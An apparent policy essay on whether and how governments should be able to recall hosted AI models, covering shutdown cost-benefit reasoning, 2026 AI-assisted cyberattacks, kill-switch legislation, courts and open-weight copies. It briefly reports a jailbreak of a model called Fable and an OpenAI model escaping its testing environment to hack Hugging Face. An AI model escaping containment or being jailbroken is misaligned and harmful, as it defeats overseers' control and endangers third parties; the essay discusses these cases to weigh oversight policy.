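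### The case for being able to recall a model

Developers often discover a model's flaws only after people have started using it. Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers all examined Fable before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would broadly defeat its safeguards, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Amazon's researchers found a narrower jailbreak within days.

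Even people who distrust the government have a strong reason to support recall powers, because a model that can't be recalled can't be reliably corrected. If a popular agent running on a hosted model turned out to be emptying its owners' bank accounts by mistake, the provider could switch the model off that evening and repair it for everyone. Nobody could do this if half a million people had their own copies, and many of them would never hear about the repair.

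The fault may also be in how the model behaves when nobody is misusing it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment and hacked the hosting site Hugging Face. The following week Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to require a "kill switch" for the most powerful models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in emergencies, including a loss of control. A company could face fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

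An official may have to decide before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. Write *q* for the chance that the danger is real, *H* for the harm the model would then do each day, and *L* for the daily loss to its users if it is off. Switching it off makes sense when

*q* × *H* > *L*

Suppose *H* is 100 and *L* is 5. An official who puts *q* at 10% expects a harm of 10, which exceeds the loss of 5, and should switch the model off. If tests over the weekend bring *q* down to 2%, the expected harm falls to 2 and the model should go back on.

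Weak evidence can justify a quick recall, but not a long one unless the tests strengthen the evidence. But the official will take the blame for an attack, while users bear the loss from a recall, so the official has a reason to leave the model off for too long.

### What attackers were using in late 2026

In September 2026 Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) adds that nobody had yet seen cyberattacks rise as fast as the number of patches. By 24 November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were taking software that security teams use to test their own defences and running it with cheap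 open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission.

A recall of hosted models would cut off the resellers' customers but leave the open models running. The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Its November warning is therefore stronger evidence that AI helps attackers than it is that recalling hosted models would stop them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more skilled attackers may avoid hosted models because providers monitor their customers.

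Stronger evidence for recall powers came a week later. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, and the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If new models can do things that the cheap ones can't, recalling them might give defenders a few months before open models catch up. That time could be valuable, since the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, according to the head of the NCSC, quoted in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

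But defenders use AI to find flaws too, so a recall that covered everyone would slow the patching it was meant to allow. Officials would have good reason to exempt software companies, banks and security agencies. Exemptions would also let a government keep the best models for itself and its friends, which makes it hard to design a recall that is both useful and safe.

The delay would not last in any case. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* predicts that AI companies' safeguards won't work in the long term, because smaller, cheaper open models will spread, including some that run on people's own computers.

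### Courts and Congress

Courts would probably be too slow to stop a short recall. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit over Fable was a week old when the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The provider has the most at stake, but it may be reluctant to sue officials it has to work with afterwards. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, but it negotiated over Fable.

Masnick (2026), who writes about technology policy, complained that the government had shut Fable down "with zero due process". He blamed the Supreme Court for encouraging this when it upheld a law against the video app TikTok in 2025. He took the ruling to mean that officials could ban any technology by citing national security. That reading goes too far, because Congress had passed the law specifically for TikTok, whereas the June letter relied on a disputed reading of export law. A court might well be less willing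 to uphold a long recall on that basis, but users would be without the model until it ruled.

Congress could set limits in advance. Most of its recent proposals would give officials more power over models, though a law that clearly defined that power would also give courts limits to enforce. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December there were three other serious bills, including MONITOR. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

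They consider a draft called the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt models. For a year and a half, then, the secretary might be able to halt models without settled standards for judging whether the orders were justified.

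Informal pressure would be harder to challenge than a formal order. In September the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president spoke of working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new body under the director of national intelligence includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If a company withdrew a model after a phone call from one of these officials, its customers would have no order to challenge in court.

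### Notice and published reasons

Under the Highland act of 1725, officials had to post a summons on the church door at least four days before people handed in their arms. Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice, according to a person close to the company. Notice made it easier for Highlanders to bury their muskets, but users of a hosted model have no copy to hide, so giving them a few days is less likely to undermine a recall. Attackers could still use those days to get as much help as possible from the model, which is a fair reason to skip the notice in a real emergency.

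Officials have less excuse for withholding their reasons afterwards. The Irish Times reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before the department restricted it. Officials may have learned something new, but outsiders couldn't tell. Publishing a jailbreak before anyone has fixed it would help attackers, so officials could show the evidence to a judge first and publish it later. They could also let each order expire after, say, two weeks unless they produced new evidence. That would make it harder to leave a model off out of caution or convenience.

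The reasons given for a recall would mainly help people notice when it no longer fits its stated purpose, for instance if the fault was fixed months ago and only approved bodies had the model back. They would not physically stop anyone from carrying out the recall.

### Other suppliers and private copies

Competing providers give users an alternative when one model disappears, as they did in June. They are a weaker restraint on a government that orders every provider to withdraw its models. Providers also have little reason to defend each other, since a recalled model's customers may switch to theirs. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also sells AI services, discussed the jailbreak with officials. However, its chief executive reportedly raised broader concerns about advanced models and did not single out Anthropic.

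Foreign suppliers are harder for a government to command. An American who lost every American model could still try a Chinese one, unless the government blocked that too, but would then depend on the Chinese government's permission. People outside the United States may lose American models without any say. The Irish Times quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, as saying that export controls were "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because they would cut off allies who were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

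Open-weight copies are the only restraint that works without anyone's cooperation. They would leave the public with agents that were some months out of date and, on most people's hardware, much weaker. This would limit how helpless a recall left people, but it would do little to stop a government from running far more capable systems in its own data centres. The attackers the NCSC described can use the same copies, so a country that relies on them as a safeguard against its government has to accept more hacking.

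### The government's own dependence

A government that depends on a model has a reason not to destroy the company that makes it. The Pentagon was reportedly still using Anthropic's models in June, despite its dispute with the company. Providers have some bargaining power as long as officials can't easily replace them. The providers' engineers could also refuse to help carry out a recall.

Exemptions weaken this restraint, because officials who keep their own access don't notice what everyone else has lost. A law could require government offices to give up a model whenever the public has to, except for a short list of defensive uses that a court or parliamentary committee had approved. The people who decide would then bear part of *L*. But some offices would do their jobs worse in an emergency, and governments would be tempted to lengthen the list of defensive uses.

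A company may also depend on the government. If most of its money comes from government contracts, it may agree to a selective recall because its largest customer is exempt. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that the government buy from several suppliers, which would protect it against a disloyal company but leave each company with less power to refuse an improper request.

### Would people give up their agents willingly?

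Better courts and protection gave Tokugawa villagers less reason to use guns against each other, but they still wanted them for shooting boar. Personal agents may likewise have some uses that better institutions would make less necessary and others that they wouldn't. Some people would want an agent to argue with an insurer's agent, check a landlord's contract or catch fraud. They would need it less for these tasks if banks refunded stolen money promptly and a public ombudsman settled small disputes within a week.

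Suppose an agent is worth 5 to its owner for protection of this kind and 3 for chores such as booking appointments. If better public services cut the value of protection to 1, the agent is still worth 4, and the owner will keep it unless there is a penalty or a good substitute. The government could offer a free public agent that did the chores just as well. Many people would probably accept it, since they already use agents that a company can switch off. But they would then be asking the government's agent to help them appeal against the government's decisions.

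Some of GPT-4o's users would not have accepted any substitute, because they thought of that model as a friend. No government has tried the exchange, so there is no direct evidence of how other owners would choose. The villagers' example suggests that better courts and policing would change how people used their agents sooner than they would persuade people to hand them over.
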